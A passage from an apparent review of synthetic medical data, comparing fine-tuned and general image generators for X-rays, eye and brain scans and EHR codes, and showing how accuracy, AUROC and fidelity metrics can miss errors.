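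The judging classifier may also have been too strict. TehraniNasab and colleagues do not report how often it recognizes each disease in real X-rays. If it finds only 40% of real enlarged hearts, then 24.1% for generated ones is not so bad. The RoentGen results also suggest this, because a classifier in that study detected cardiomegaly as well in generated images as in real ones. The two results don't contradict each other, because the RoentGen study measured AUROC, and a classifier can rank sick patients above healthy ones while scoring most of the sick patients below its cutoff for "present".

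The classifier may also react to things other than disease. BitFit's images were often blurry and sometimes in color, yet they had the highest score for lung opacity, perhaps because blur looks like a hazy lung. But a strict or unreliable classifier can't fully explain the results, because the same classifier scored all six methods and detected cardiomegaly nearly five times as often after full U-Net tuning as after LoRA.

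Fine-tuning the text encoder along with the U-Net lowered the score for all five diseases, whereas joint training gave more realistic images with RoentGen. The length of training might explain the difference. Chambon and colleagues measured how well RoentGen's text encoder grouped similar reports, and its score fell from 40.5 to 23.2 after 1,000 steps and to 18.1 after 12,500, then rose to 30.2 after 60,000. Stopping joint training early could therefore leave the encoder worse than it was at the start.

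Changing the VAE is risky for a different reason. The U-Net learned to work with the original encoder's grids, and retraining the encoder changes what the numbers in those grids mean. *Quantitative Comparison of Fine-Tuning Techniques for Pretrained Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) found that retraining the encoder on radar images often made the model unstable or reduced its output to a few kinds of image. Something similar may have happened in the chest X-ray experiment, where tuning the VAE along with the U-Net gave the lowest Vendi score, 2.59, and good results only for pneumothorax.

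### Accuracies that a constant answer would reach

TehraniNasab and colleagues also trained classifiers entirely on the generated images and tested them on real ones. They report accuracies of up to 90.9% and describe LoRA and DoRA as transferring robustly to real data, especially for pneumothorax and "No Finding".

Accuracy is easy to misread when a label is rare. The paper gives the number of test images with each label but not the total, which can be worked out from a few of the accuracies. The calculation that follows is new and does not come from the study. If the test set has about 28,600 images, a classifier that never assigns "No Finding" is right in 1 − 2,591/28,600 = 90.9% of cases. Always answering "absent" gives 89.4% for pneumothorax, 67.8% for edema and 48.8% for lung opacity. These are the four accuracies published for full U-Net tuning, and any total from 28,601 to 28,629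 reproduces all of them to one decimal place.

| Finding | Always "absent" | U-Net | U-Net + text encoder | LoRA | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 84.2% | 37.4% | 77.9% | 35.3% | 80.6% |
| Lung opacity | 48.8% | 48.8% | 54.0% | 47.6% | 54.0% |
| Edema | 67.8% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 60.2% | 67.8% |
| No Finding | 90.9% | 90.9% | 81.0% | 75.8% | 90.9% |
| Pneumothorax | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 86.4% | 89.4% |
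| Pleural effusion | 54.7% | 51.5% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 55.3% |

Of the 36 published accuracies, 12 equal the score a classifier would get by giving every patient the same answer, 21 are lower and only 3 are higher, by at most about five percentage points. Four exact matches in one row are hard to explain unless those classifiers gave all or nearly all patients the same answer. This would be expected if the generated "edema" and "No Finding" images looked alike, because the classifiers would have had no difference to learn.

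The classifiers may have some use, because a classifier that is less accurate than always giving the same answer can still rank sick patients above healthy ones. AUROC would have measured this. The study also has no classifier trained on real images, so we can't tell how hard the test set is. But the accuracies don't support the claim that the generated images are useful for training, or show which tuning method is best.

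### More data and more careful captions

The strongest evidence that these gaps can shrink comes from ChexGen, which Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*. ChexGen keeps Stable Diffusion's VAE but replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its frozen text encoder can process up to 120 tokens, compared with CLIP's 77, so it can take longer reports.

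Ji and colleagues trained ChexGen in two stages. For the first, they collected 959,206 X-rays from eight public datasets on four continents. Most of these came with labels instead of written reports, so GPT-4 turned the labels into short descriptions and a second language model checked them. For the second, they trained at a higher resolution on 45,000 X-rays from the Boston hospital, with summaries written by radiologists.

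The researchers compared ChexGen with RoentGen on 3,500 held-out cases from the Boston hospital. They ran a disease classifier on each real X-ray and on an image generated from its report. The correlation between the two sets of disease scores was 0.59 for ChexGen and 0.45 for RoentGen. Even a perfect generator would not reach 1, because a short summary doesn't describe everything in an X-ray. Two radiologists also rated ChexGen's images as closer to the reports, with averages of 1.41 and 0.49 on the scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.73 and −0.14 for RoentGen.

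ChexGen's images also helped train classifiers. Adding twice as many generated images as real ones raised a classifier's average AUROC over 14 labels from 0.780 to 0.801. RoentGen's images raised it to only 0.785, a gain that could be due to chance. For lung lesions, one of RoentGen's weak points, ChexGen's images raised the AUROC from 0.674 to 0.708. On a separate Vietnamese dataset, the average over six labels rose from 0.708 to 0.734, so the benefit extended beyond the Boston hospital.

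These results show that a model can learn more of the findings, but they don't show which change made the difference. Compared with RoentGen's main model, ChexGen had 25 times as many images, a different network, a longer text input and a two-stage schedule. Ji and colleagues also caution that ChexGen's ability to represent rare conditions needs more validation, and those are the conditions for which a hospital would most want synthetic images.

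Better prompts can improve generated images without any change to the generator. Radiologists' reports often include things that no single image can show, such as "unchanged since yesterday". In *JustLLMGRPO*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) froze a generator already trained on chest X-rays and had a language model rewrite the prompts. This halved the Fréchet distance, a measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. But the images matched the original reports less well, and the alignment score fell from 0.695 to 0.609. Training the rewriting model with feedback on the images raised the score to 0.696 and kept the gain in realism.

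A generator focused on small findings can also produce them. *A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection* (2026) generates patches that contain a lung nodule of a chosen shape. Three radiologists reviewed 25 real and 25 generated nodules and judged 90% of the real ones and 80% of the generated ones to be real. A nodule fills far more of a patch than of a whole chest X-ray, so errors in it contribute more to the loss.

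### Hospital codes

For patient records, the best counter-evidence is SynEHR, a system that generates a patient's next hospital visit as a list of codes for diagnoses, procedures, drugs and laboratory tests. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to adapt three open language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and added two small modules, one for the time between visits and one for the relations between types of code. They trained the system on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two collections of records from the Boston hospital that also supplied RoentGen's X-rays.

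The MIMIC-IV data, with 24,062 different diagnosis codes, are close to the long diagnosis column that the lock-in experiments didn't test. Li and colleagues compared how often each code occurs in real and generated visits using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which, like TVD, is 0 for identical distributions. The version based on Llama 3.1 had a divergence of 0.026 for diagnoses, so by a general inequality between the two measures, its TVD can't be above 0.23. Qwen, with 100 examples in its prompt, had a TVD of 0.83 for the 494 job titles. So fine-tuning can bring a long list of codes much closer to its real frequencies.

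The comparison is limited because SynEHR continues the history of an existing patient, and chronic diagnoses tend to recur from visit to visit, so part of the right answer is already in the input. The divergence can also be low even when codes are missing. If a generator dropped every rare code, and those codes made up 2% of all entries, the divergence would be only about 0.007, though that 2% could include thousands of different diagnoses.

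Methods other than LoRA also worked, and some did better on certain measures. On MIMIC-IV, an older diffusion model called MedDiff had a lower divergence for diagnoses (0.014) than SynEHR, but it was much worse at predicting which codes come next for a given patient. On MIMIC-III, the language model EHR2Path had a divergence of 0.042, compared with 0.079 for SynEHR.

Li and colleagues also trained models on the generated records to predict respiratory failure, shock and death in real patients. The average AUROC was 0.822 for the Llama version of SynEHR, slightly above the best competitor's 0.813. Like the *Pixels Under Pressure* experiment, this one didn't include a model trained on the real records, so it doesn't show how much information was lost in the generated records.

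### How much target data does adaptation need?

Five images per class were enough for Stable Diffusion to generate a recognizable effusion, but not a varied set of patients. de Wilde and colleagues used textual inversion on prostate MRI with somewhat more images, then trained a cancer classifier on 2,000 generated images and tested it on real ones. When the generator was trained on 100 real images per class, the classifier's AUROC was 0.766, close to the 0.780 of a classifier trained on the same 200 real images. When the generator was trained on only 10 cases, the AUROC fell to 0.562.

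Even with 100 images per class, adding generated images to the real ones did not always help. The AUROC rose from 0.780 to 0.803 for prostate cancer but only from 0.732 to 0.737 for cardiomegaly, and it fell from 0.878 to 0.862 for cancer in tissue samples.

A classifier trained on 1,100 synthetic images from a version of RoentGen fine-tuned on a small subset of the training set had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.73 for one trained on 1,100 real images. With the full training set and 30,000 images, the gap narrowed, with AUROCs of 0.80 for synthetic images and 0.82 for real ones. Chambon and colleagues also found that the model overfitted when fine-tuned on only a few hundred images.

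SynEHR suggests something similar for records. Its divergence for diagnosis codes was about three times as high on MIMIC-III, with 1,795 patients, as on MIMIC-IV, with 56,028. The amount of training data explains only part of this gap, because the two collections differ in other ways and small samples give higher divergences by chance alone. *EHRAdapt* (2026), which is aimed at rare clinical events, uses far more data, continuing the pre-training of language models on the records of about 4 million patients in northern California.

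ChexGen's most striking result depended on more real data than it first appears. A classifier trained first on generated images and then on 1% of the real ones reached an AUROC of 0.786, slightly better than the 0.781 of a classifier trained on all the real images and no generated ones. Ji and colleagues produced the generated images from the summaries and labels of all 45,000 real training cases, and had also trained ChexGen on those cases. A hospital with only 450 X-rays could not repeat this on its own. It could benefit from a generator that somebody else had trained, if its patients and scanners were similar enough to those in the generator's training data.

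There is also no safe default for how many of the weights to train. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies of models that interpret medical images and found no consistent ranking among leaving a model frozen, light methods such as LoRA, and full fine-tuning. Only 24.5% of the studies had confirmed external validation, so even a clear ranking might not have held at another hospital. The findings may also not apply to models that generate images.

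The number of images that show a given feature matters more than the total number of images. *Pixels Under Pressure* shows that even thousands of examples may not be enough when the captions are vague. A hospital that wants 100 examples of a finding, the number per class that worked for prostate MRI, would need about 20,000 X-rays if 0.5% of them show the finding.

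## When does general knowledge help instead of harm?

A hospital with too few scans to fine-tune a generator can use one trained elsewhere. The generated data may add information that the hospital lacks, but they also add the generator's errors. Which effect is larger depends on how much the generated data differ from the target data and how much real data the hospital has.

Suppose the clinic from the earlier sections uses its 60 records to estimate how common the disease is among its patients. The true rate is 10%, but an estimate from 60 patients typically misses it by 3.9 percentage points. The clinic could average its own rate with the rate in a very large synthetic dataset, giving the synthetic rate a weight w. The expected squared error of this average is

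(1 − w)² × 0.0015 + w² × b²

where 0.0015 is the variance of an estimate from 60 patients and b is the gap between the synthetic rate and the true one. A larger w reduces the first term, the variance, and increases the second, the squared bias. The total is smallest when w = 0.0015 / (0.0015 + b²). The table gives the typical errors in percentage points:

| Real patients | Synthetic rate | Best w | Error, real data only | Error, best w | Error, w = 50% |
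|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12% | 79% | 3.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 40% | 2% | 3.9 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 6,000 | 12% | 4% | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.0 |

Synthetic data that are off by two points cut the error by more than half when the clinic has 60 records, but barely help when it has 6,000. The ungrounded 40% records hardly help even at their best weight, and at equal weight they roughly quadruple the error.

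The clinic can't calculate the best weight, though, because it doesn't know b. With only 60 patients, it can't tell whether a synthetic rate of 12% is closer to the truth than its own observed rate.

### A bound on the error of a trained model

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, derive a similar trade-off for trained models. They consider a model that minimizes

(1 − w) × (average loss on N real records) + w × (expected loss on the synthetic distribution)

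and show that its expected error on new real data is, up to a constant factor, at most

R* + w·ξ·W + (1 − w)·L^(2d/(d+2))·Δ^(2/(d+2)), where Δ = c₁·R*/w + c₂/(w·N) + c₃·W

R* is the error of the best possible model of the chosen type. W is the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic distributions, which measures how far the records in one would have to move to turn it into the other. L limits how sharply the model's output can change with its input, d is roughly the number of independent ways the real data vary, and ξ, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants.

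The term w·ξ·W is the bias, which grows with the weight on synthetic data and with the distance between the synthetic and real data. The last term reflects how much the trained model would change if one real record were different. It shrinks as N grows, and also as w grows, because the synthetic part of the training data stays the same whichever patients the hospital sampled. If W is 0, the best w is 1, so the hospital should generate as much data as it can. Otherwise, the bound falls and then rises as w increases.

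For kernel regression, a simpler type of model, Shidani and colleagues also estimate that the best number of synthetic records grows with roughly the three-quarters power of the number of real ones. A hospital with ten times as many real records should therefore add only about 5.6 times as many synthetic ones.

The main bound holds only if W is small enough and N large enough, so it does not cover a generator as far off as the one behind the 40% figure. It also treats the synthetic data as unlimited, which ignores their sampling noise. Because the bound is an upper limit, the w that minimizes it may not minimize the actual error.

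### Near and distant brain scans

To test the prediction, the team used MRI scans from clinical trials in multiple sclerosis, a disease that leaves visible lesions in the brain. They trained a model on 100 scans, or about 4,500 slices, to outline the lesions, and measured its loss on 20 other scans. They generated synthetic slices with a diffusion model and varied the amount from a quarter to eight times that of the real data.

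Adding more real scans kept improving the model, while adding synthetic slices improved it up to about two per real slice and then made it worse.

The team then made the synthetic data more distant by stopping the diffusion model's 600-step denoising process 50, 150 or 300 steps early, which left noise in the images. The loss still fell and then rose, but the curve became sharper as the noise increased.

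In a second experiment, the team trained the 100-scan model on real scans from one of the collection's two research companies and tested it on scans from the other. Adding fully denoised synthetic slices that imitated the test company's scans improved the results significantly. But adding more real scans from the training company could work better than adding the slices that still had 300 steps of noise. This fits a version of the bound for such cases, which favors whichever data source is closer to the target.

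Shidani and colleagues recommend one to two synthetic images per real one. Their formula for the best ratio gave 1.96 for the brain scans, close to the best ratio observed, but only 0.12 after they rescaled the pixel values. Rescaling doesn't change what a scan shows, so a hospital can't rely on the formula and would have to test several ratios.

The experiment is also limited evidence about general knowledge. The diffusion model had learned from the rest of the test company's scans, part of a collection of more than 200,000, so its output carried information from many more real scans than the 100 in the training set. The distant images were noisy versions of the right kind of scan. The experiment did not test sharp images that show the wrong kind of patient, which a general model may produce.

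### What the generator has to know

Kulynych and colleagues distinguish two sources of synthetic training data. In bootstrapped augmentation, a hospital trains a generator on its own records and adds the output to them. This may smooth out chance features, but it can't add information about patients the hospital has never seen. In the experiments they review, it performed about as well as, or slightly better than, much simpler methods, such as repeating the rare cases or interpolating between them.

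An external source, such as another hospital's data or a pre-trained model, can help more if it contains information about the target that the hospital's own data lack. Kulynych and colleagues describe a case in which Ktena and colleagues trained image generators on outside collections that included unlabeled images from the site where the classifiers would be used. They then generated images of poorly represented groups, which made the classifiers more consistent across groups and better at new sites.

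The hospital still needs labeled target data for testing, though less than it would need for training. A few hundred cases may be too few to train a model but enough to check whether synthetic data improved it.

Pooling synthetic records with real ones can make a statistical estimate look more precise than it is. If the clinic pooled its 60 records with 6,000 ungrounded synthetic ones and used the standard formula, it would estimate a disease rate of 39.7%, plus or minus 1.2 points, when the true rate is 10%. The formula counts every record as a real patient and doesn't account for the generator's error.

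Some methods correct for this error. Prediction-powered inference uses a model to predict a missing value, such as a treatment outcome, for many real patients. It then measures the model's average error on a smaller group whose outcomes are known and uses that error to correct the estimate. Kulynych and colleagues report that Poulet and colleagues used this approach to increase the statistical power of clinical trials. But the method covers only certain estimates, such as means and some regressions, and it fills gaps in real patients' records. Research on similar guarantees for wholly artificial patients has only recently begun.

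### Training on images from a general generator

Nano Banana, Google's general image generator, is a more direct test because it was not fine-tuned on medical images for the task. Peng, Lam and colleagues (*Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, 2026) used it to make 300 images for each of three tasks, half with the disease and half without. The prompts were text only, with no real scans. For each task, the team trained a classifier on 220 of the images, used 30 to choose the best version and 50 for a first test, and then tested it on real images.

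For pneumonia and kidney stones, the researchers compared the results with those of classifiers trained on the same number of real images from another collection. For retinal detachment, where the retina comes away from the back of the eye, they fine-tuned VisionFM, a foundation model for eye images, on real photographs.

| Task and real test images | AUROC, trained on Nano Banana images | AUROC, comparison model |
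|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, RSNA (14,863 chest X-rays) | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Pneumonia, children (5,856 chest X-rays) | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Kidney stones (4,122 CT slices) | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Retinal detachment, public (1,149 photographs) | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Retinal detachment, private (141 photographs) | 0.663 | 0.628 |

The 220 images from a general model were enough to train a fairly good pneumonia classifier, at least for RSNA, a public dataset from a radiology competition. Real images did better in all three matched comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.05. None of the differences on pneumonia and kidney stones was statistically significant, but that does not show that the generated images are as good as real ones. To establish that, a study would have to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Peng and colleagues state that their study was not designed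 to do this.

The classifiers trained on real data had only 220 images from a different collection, so they faced a distribution shift too. The comparison shows what a developer with almost no data could gain, but it provides little evidence about a hospital with thousands of its own X-rays. A third classifier, trained on the same number of images from a fine-tuned radiograph generator, did about as well as the Nano Banana one on the children's X-rays and better on RSNA.

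The chest classifier had an AUROC of 0.994 on the 50 held-out Nano Banana images but only 0.792 on the children's X-rays. Part of this drop comes from age, because the generated X-rays showed adults. The classifier trained on real images also reached only 0.845 on the children. But even on RSNA, the chest classifier scored well below 0.994, probably because the held-out images shared the generator's patterns, including a clear difference between "healthy" and "pneumonia" that real patients don't always show.

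Most of the generator's chest X-rays extended below the chest, and all its images carried a digital watermark, neither of which had anything to do with disease. Cropping the bottom 30% of each X-ray raised the AUROC from 0.643 to 0.792 on the children's images and from 0.865 to 0.877 on RSNA. General knowledge of how pneumonia looks was therefore of little use for the children until the framing matched that of real X-rays.

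### The drop on the private eye cohort

The largest drop in the table is for retinal detachment. The classifier trained on Nano Banana images scored 0.963 on the public photographs but 0.663 on photographs from the Human Phenotype Project, a private research cohort of people aged 40 to 75. VisionFM's score fell slightly more, from 0.937 to 0.628, so the drop is not specific to synthetic training data.

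Peng and colleagues think the private photographs are harder to classify. Maps of the image regions the classifier relied on support this, since it used the detached area in obvious cases but mostly the blood vessels and optic nerve in subtle ones. The researchers also caution that Nano Banana's pre-training data may have included public test images, which would inflate the public result.

The private cohort, with 30 detachments and 111 healthy eyes, is too small to show which classifier was better. By a standard approximation, an AUROC near 0.66 is uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction at this sample size. The published interval, 0.627 to 0.698, is much narrower and probably understates the uncertainty. The 0.3 drop in AUROC is still too large to be due to chance.

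Calibration results were mixed. On the children's X-rays and the kidney scans, the classifier trained on generated images predicted risks closer to the real rates than the comparison model did. On RSNA and the eye photographs, the comparison models generally did better, and training on generated images tended to produce risks that were too high. The proportions of the training data may explain part of this overestimate. Half of the generated eye photographs showed a detachment, compared with 11% of the public test set, and that difference alone would overstate the odds by a factor of about eight.

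### When the images did not follow the request

The AUROC can be good even when the generator ignores part of the prompt. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues generated ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck for people of a specified age or body mass index (BMI). They showed an ultrasound expert 50 pairs of images with different BMIs and asked which person was heavier. The expert was right for 18 pairs, wrong for 16, and could not tell for the other 16. That is 52.9% correct among the pairs the expert could judge, about the same as guessing. The same expert rated these images 4.0 out of 5 on average for clinical plausibility.

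Age was somewhat easier to recognize. The expert could not judge 14 of the 50 pairs, but identified the older person in two thirds of the rest. This result is also based on one reader, so it is uncertain.

Nano Banana had more trouble with images whose parts depend on each other. A Doppler ultrasound combines a picture of the artery, colors that show blood flow, and a graph of blood speed. A narrowed artery usually makes blood flow faster, so the three parts should agree, but in the generated images they often did not. For example, a plaque might appear in the picture without the expected change in flow or speed. The expert correctly sorted 65.3% of the images into four grades of narrowing, but gave this set the lowest plausibility score, 3.47 out of 5. The model seems to have learned what each part looks like but not how the parts are physically related.

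The generator sometimes added features that nobody had requested. Peng and colleagues warn that a prompt mentioning only older age can produce large plaques or severe narrowing. GPT-4 made the same kind of error when nearly all its sarcoidosis patients were Black. In both cases, the model turns a real association into a rule. A classifier trained on such images could learn that older arteries are always diseased, and then underestimate the age of people with healthy arteries. The team's final prompt therefore requested mostly healthy subjects and told the model to avoid stereotypical plaques.

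In the kidney scans, by contrast, the model drew normal anatomy better than disease, like the fine-tuned chest X-ray generators in the previous section. An expert rated the generated scans without stones 4.92 out of 5 for plausibility and those with stones 3.40. The scans with stones often lost points because the stones were too round.

### Adding images of underrepresented groups

The carotid images were meant to help a classifier that estimates a person's age group. Its 7,132 real training images included few people aged 44 or under and few aged 60 or over. Peng and colleagues added 120 generated images for each of these groups, or about 3% more data:

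| Age group | AUROC, real data only | AUROC, 240 generated images added | AUROC, 240 real images replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 or under | 0.748 | 0.777 | 0.743 |
| 60 or over | 0.790 | 0.814 | 0.823 |

Both groups gained when the team added generated images. In the last column, the team replaced 120 real images from each group with generated ones, keeping the training set the same size. The older group still gained, so its improvement does not come only from having more data. The younger group did not gain, and its score fell from 0.400 to 0.367 on a second measure, which focuses on how reliably the classifier finds the group's members. The intervals before and after overlap in every case, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

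The BMI results show why a gain does not prove that the generator supplied the right information. After the team added 100 generated images of people with a BMI of 17 to 25, the average error of a model that estimates BMI fell from 1.85 to 1.80 points, yet the expert could not see the BMI differences in such images. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the model learned something about BMI or benefited from other features of the images. Adding the same images with shuffled BMI labels could test this, because an equal drop in error would show that the labels had contributed nothing.

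The team also applied the age classifier to 633 people in a separate study and compared those whose arteries looked old for their age with those whose arteries looked young. The two groups differed significantly in blood glucose when the classifier was trained with generated images, but not when it was trained without them (p = 0.43). The team concludes that the generated images helped the classifier learn more about vascular health. This evidence is weak because the team examined several health measures and had only 71 people in each group. Finding a significant difference with one classifier but not the other also doesn't show that the two classifiers differ from each other.

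Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test on eye disease in *Boosting foundation models for rare eye disease diagnosis*. They built EyeDiff by training Stable Diffusion on 42,048 eye images of 14 types. EyeDiff is a specialized generator, but it still serves as an outside source of images for a hospital with few cases of a disease. For each of 11 datasets, the team generated enough images to make every disease as common as the most common category. They then fine-tuned RETFound, a foundation model for diagnosing eye disease, on the real and generated images together. As a control, they balanced the data by repeating real images (oversampling).

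The clearest gain was for early glaucoma, where EyeDiff raised the AUROC from 0.860 to 0.927. Oversampling alone reached 0.895, so about half of the gain did not need a generator. Averaged over the 11 datasets (a calculation not in the study), AUROC rose by 0.015 with EyeDiff and by 0.007 with oversampling. EyeDiff beat oversampling on ten of the 11.

Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but their own results are more mixed:

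| Dataset | Underrepresented class | AUROC for that class, before and after | AUROC for the whole dataset, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma Fundus | Early glaucoma | 0.860 → 0.927 | 0.950 → 0.959 |
| IDRiD | Mild retinopathy | 0.772 → 0.817 | 0.826 → 0.837 |
| APTOS 2019 | Severe retinopathy | 0.867 → 0.914 | 0.946 → 0.945 |
| MESSIDOR-2 | Proliferative retinopathy | 0.960 → 0.980 | 0.884 → 0.879 |
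| PAPILA | Glaucoma | 0.754 → 0.795 | 0.820 → 0.814 |

Performance on the underrepresented class improved in all five datasets, but overall performance fell slightly in three. This may be worth it if the rare disease is the one doctors are most likely to miss. The gains are also less certain than they look because the test sets contain few patients from these classes, including only five with mild retinopathy and 11 with proliferative retinopathy.

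EyeDiff's training data included images from two of the 11 datasets. All 2,064 images in one of them, OCTDL, were in the training data, so the gain there from 0.982 to 0.996 is weak evidence of a benefit for new patients. The other supplied most of the rare diseases, for which the AUROC rose from 0.871 to 0.919. On a collection of rare and common eye diseases that EyeDiff had not trained on, the AUROC rose from 0.613 to 0.663, compared with 0.650 for oversampling.

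### Editing real images

A general model can also change one detail in a real scan. The patient's anatomy and the look of the scanner then come from the target domain, and the model supplies only the detail. Peng and colleagues used Nano Banana this way to test existing classifiers. They added a small calcified scar, a harmless finding, to 100 normal chest X-rays and left 100 X-rays with pneumonia unchanged. The AUROC of a chest X-ray foundation model fell from 0.965 to 0.957 because it gave some of the healthy patients slightly higher pneumonia scores. When they instead removed printed labels and markers from all 200 images, the AUROC hardly changed (0.967), which suggests that the editing itself did not cause the drop.

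Editing could also correct generated images. When the team gave Nano Banana an expert's comments on ten of the weaker kidney scans as instructions, the scans' average plausibility score rose from 3.10 to 4.30.

Adding a whole disease is harder. *Med-Banana* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image editors on adding a named disease to healthy brain scans, chest X-rays and eye photographs. Two trained annotators scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which editor had made them. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, a general model, had the highest average at 6.9. Two open editors that the team had fine-tuned on medical edits averaged 5.3 and 5.4, even though they could retry after a failed attempt. So a strong general model did better here than weaker models with medical training.

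GPT-Image-2 also changed the original scan more than the two fine-tuned editors did. On a measure of visual difference, where 0 means identical, its edits scored 0.229, compared with 0.158 and 0.146 for the fine-tuned editors. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a more visible disease changes more of the image, but the model could also have altered anatomy that it should have left alone.

Across all the editors, the average score was also higher for chest X-rays (6.4) than for brain MRI (4.8), with pituitary tumors lowest at 3.9. Chest X-rays are probably much more common than brain scans in the public images that general models learn from, but the study did not test whether this explains the difference.

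## Which errors do the usual quality measures miss?

Peng and colleagues found that an expert can judge an ultrasound image plausible without being able to see the body weight that the prompt specified. The other common quality measures have gaps too, and an invented example shows several of them. Diabetes affects 5% of group A and 15% of group B, and the groups are equally large. A generator produces artificial patients with a diabetes rate of 10% in both groups.

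| Share of all patients | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, with diabetes | 2.5% | 5% |
| Group A, without diabetes | 47.5% | 45% |
| Group B, with diabetes | 7.5% | 5% |
| Group B, without diabetes | 42.5% | 45% |

### One column at a time

The overall diabetes rate is 10% in both the real and synthetic data, and each group makes up half of the patients in both. The TVD of each column is therefore 0. Yet the synthetic data raise the diabetes rate in group A from 5% to 10% and lower it in group B from 15% to 10%. A health agency that used the synthetic data to decide where to open a diabetes clinic would see no reason to prefer either group.

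*Beyond Marginals* (2026) lists nine ways synthetic data can fail and reports that tests of single columns miss five of them. One of these is conditional collapse, as in the diabetes example. Another is a broken link between tables, such as a laboratory result that belongs to no patient.

### Pairs of columns

The next step is to compare relations between columns. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) describes a common way to do this. For two numerical columns, a program compares the correlation in the real data with that in the synthetic data. For two categorical columns, it compares how often each combination of values occurs in each. It then averages the results over all pairs.

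This measure registers the diabetes error only faintly. The TVD between the two columns of the table above is 0.05, but a dataset with 20 columns has 190 column pairs. If the other 189 are perfect, the average error is 0.0003. Nobody would notice the diabetes error without looking at the pairs one by one.

Synthetic data can match every column and every pair of columns in the real data and still get the relationship among three columns wrong. Suppose a symptom occurs in 15% of women who take a drug and 5% of women who don't, but in 5% of men who take it and 15% of men who don't. If there are equal numbers of women and men, and half of each take the drug, the symptom affects 10% of women, 10% of men, 10% of users and 10% of non-users. Synthetic data with a 10% rate for all four combinations of sex and drug use would match every column and every pair, but the drug would appear harmless for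 women.

A correlation also measures only linear relations. Very low and very high blood sodium are both dangerous, so the correlation between sodium and death can be close to zero both in real patients and in synthetic patients whose sodium has no effect on death.

Even measures of the whole joint distribution can be too coarse to catch these errors. *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* (2025) tested them on a simulated treatment study by breaking one part of the data at a time. In one version, every patient had the same characteristics. In another, nobody received the treatment, and in a third, the outcome did not depend on the treatment. A researcher could not properly estimate a treatment effect from any of the three, but the standard scores did not reflect this. The most responsive score, which measures how much of the real data's variety the synthetic data cover,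 still understated the damage.

There is also no consensus on concise quality measures for large health datasets, according to *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (Escudié, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven generators on four datasets. Koul and colleagues propose thresholds, including a divergence from the real distribution of at most 10% and a loss of sensitivity of at most 5% in underrepresented groups. The diabetes data, with a divergence of 0.05 (5%), would pass the first threshold. They could still fail the second, which can only be detected by testing the groups separately.

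### Telling real records from synthetic ones

Evaluators also train a classifier to separate real records from synthetic ones. If its AUROC is near 0.5, they usually conclude that the synthetic data are realistic. In the diabetes example, the best possible classifier using each person's group and diagnosis reaches an AUROC of only 0.535, because most people in both datasets have no diabetes and their records look the same.

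Quality measures can also penalize good data. Nurses often round blood pressure to a multiple of ten, so a classifier could identify artificial patients from unrounded values alone, even if the data are sound for every medical purpose.

The result also depends on what the classifier can measure. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) compared 500 real brain scans with 500 from a diffusion model. They used a pre-trained network to convert each scan into a list of numbers, then scored the scan by its distance from the center of a reference set of real scans. With a network trained on everyday photographs, the AUROC for separating real from generated scans was 0.555, so the generated scans seemed almost indistinguishable from real ones. With a network trained on radiology images, it was 0.819.

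### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

Training a model on synthetic records and testing it on real patients comes closest to actual use, because the final score comes from real patients, but it covers only one task. If the model predicts death well, that is little evidence that the synthetic records have the right diabetes rates. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) also reports that statistical fidelity is a poor predictor of performance on such tasks, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

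A model's accuracy may be no better than that of always giving the same answer, as with the generated chest X-rays, and AUROC does not detect wrong risk levels. Calibration does, but only on average over the patients the evaluator includes. A model trained on the synthetic diabetes data with group as its only predictor gives everyone a risk of 10%. Exactly 10% of real people have diabetes, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But a clinic that used it to invite everyone with a risk above 12% would invite nobody, although group B contains three quarters of the cases.

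### A cohort with a known structure

In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) looked for such errors in data whose true structure they knew. Their cohort, PRIME-CVD, has 50,000 simulated adults who start without cardiovascular disease, and 4% of them have a cardiovascular event within five years. A program generated the cohort from published Australian health statistics and a hand-drawn graph of which variables cause which.

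The team trained four generators on this cohort:

- a generative adversarial network (GAN)
- a hybrid of a GAN and an autoencoder
- a diffusion model
- a masked model, which starts from a real record, hides some of its values and fills them in again

All four had a term in their training that penalized any difference between the real and synthetic correlation matrices.

Kuo and colleagues conclude from plots that all four generators reproduced the marginal distributions, but their appendix contradicts this for some of the generators. In the GAN's data, the share of non-smokers was 14 to 21 percentage points too high in each of five groups defined by social deprivation. In the diffusion model's data, the median age was 10 to 12 years too high in every group. Because these errors go in the same direction in every group, they can hardly cancel out across the whole dataset. The masked model matched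 the real data most closely, perhaps because it keeps part of each real record. It hides a quarter of the values in each of three rounds, so about 42% of the values stay unchanged.

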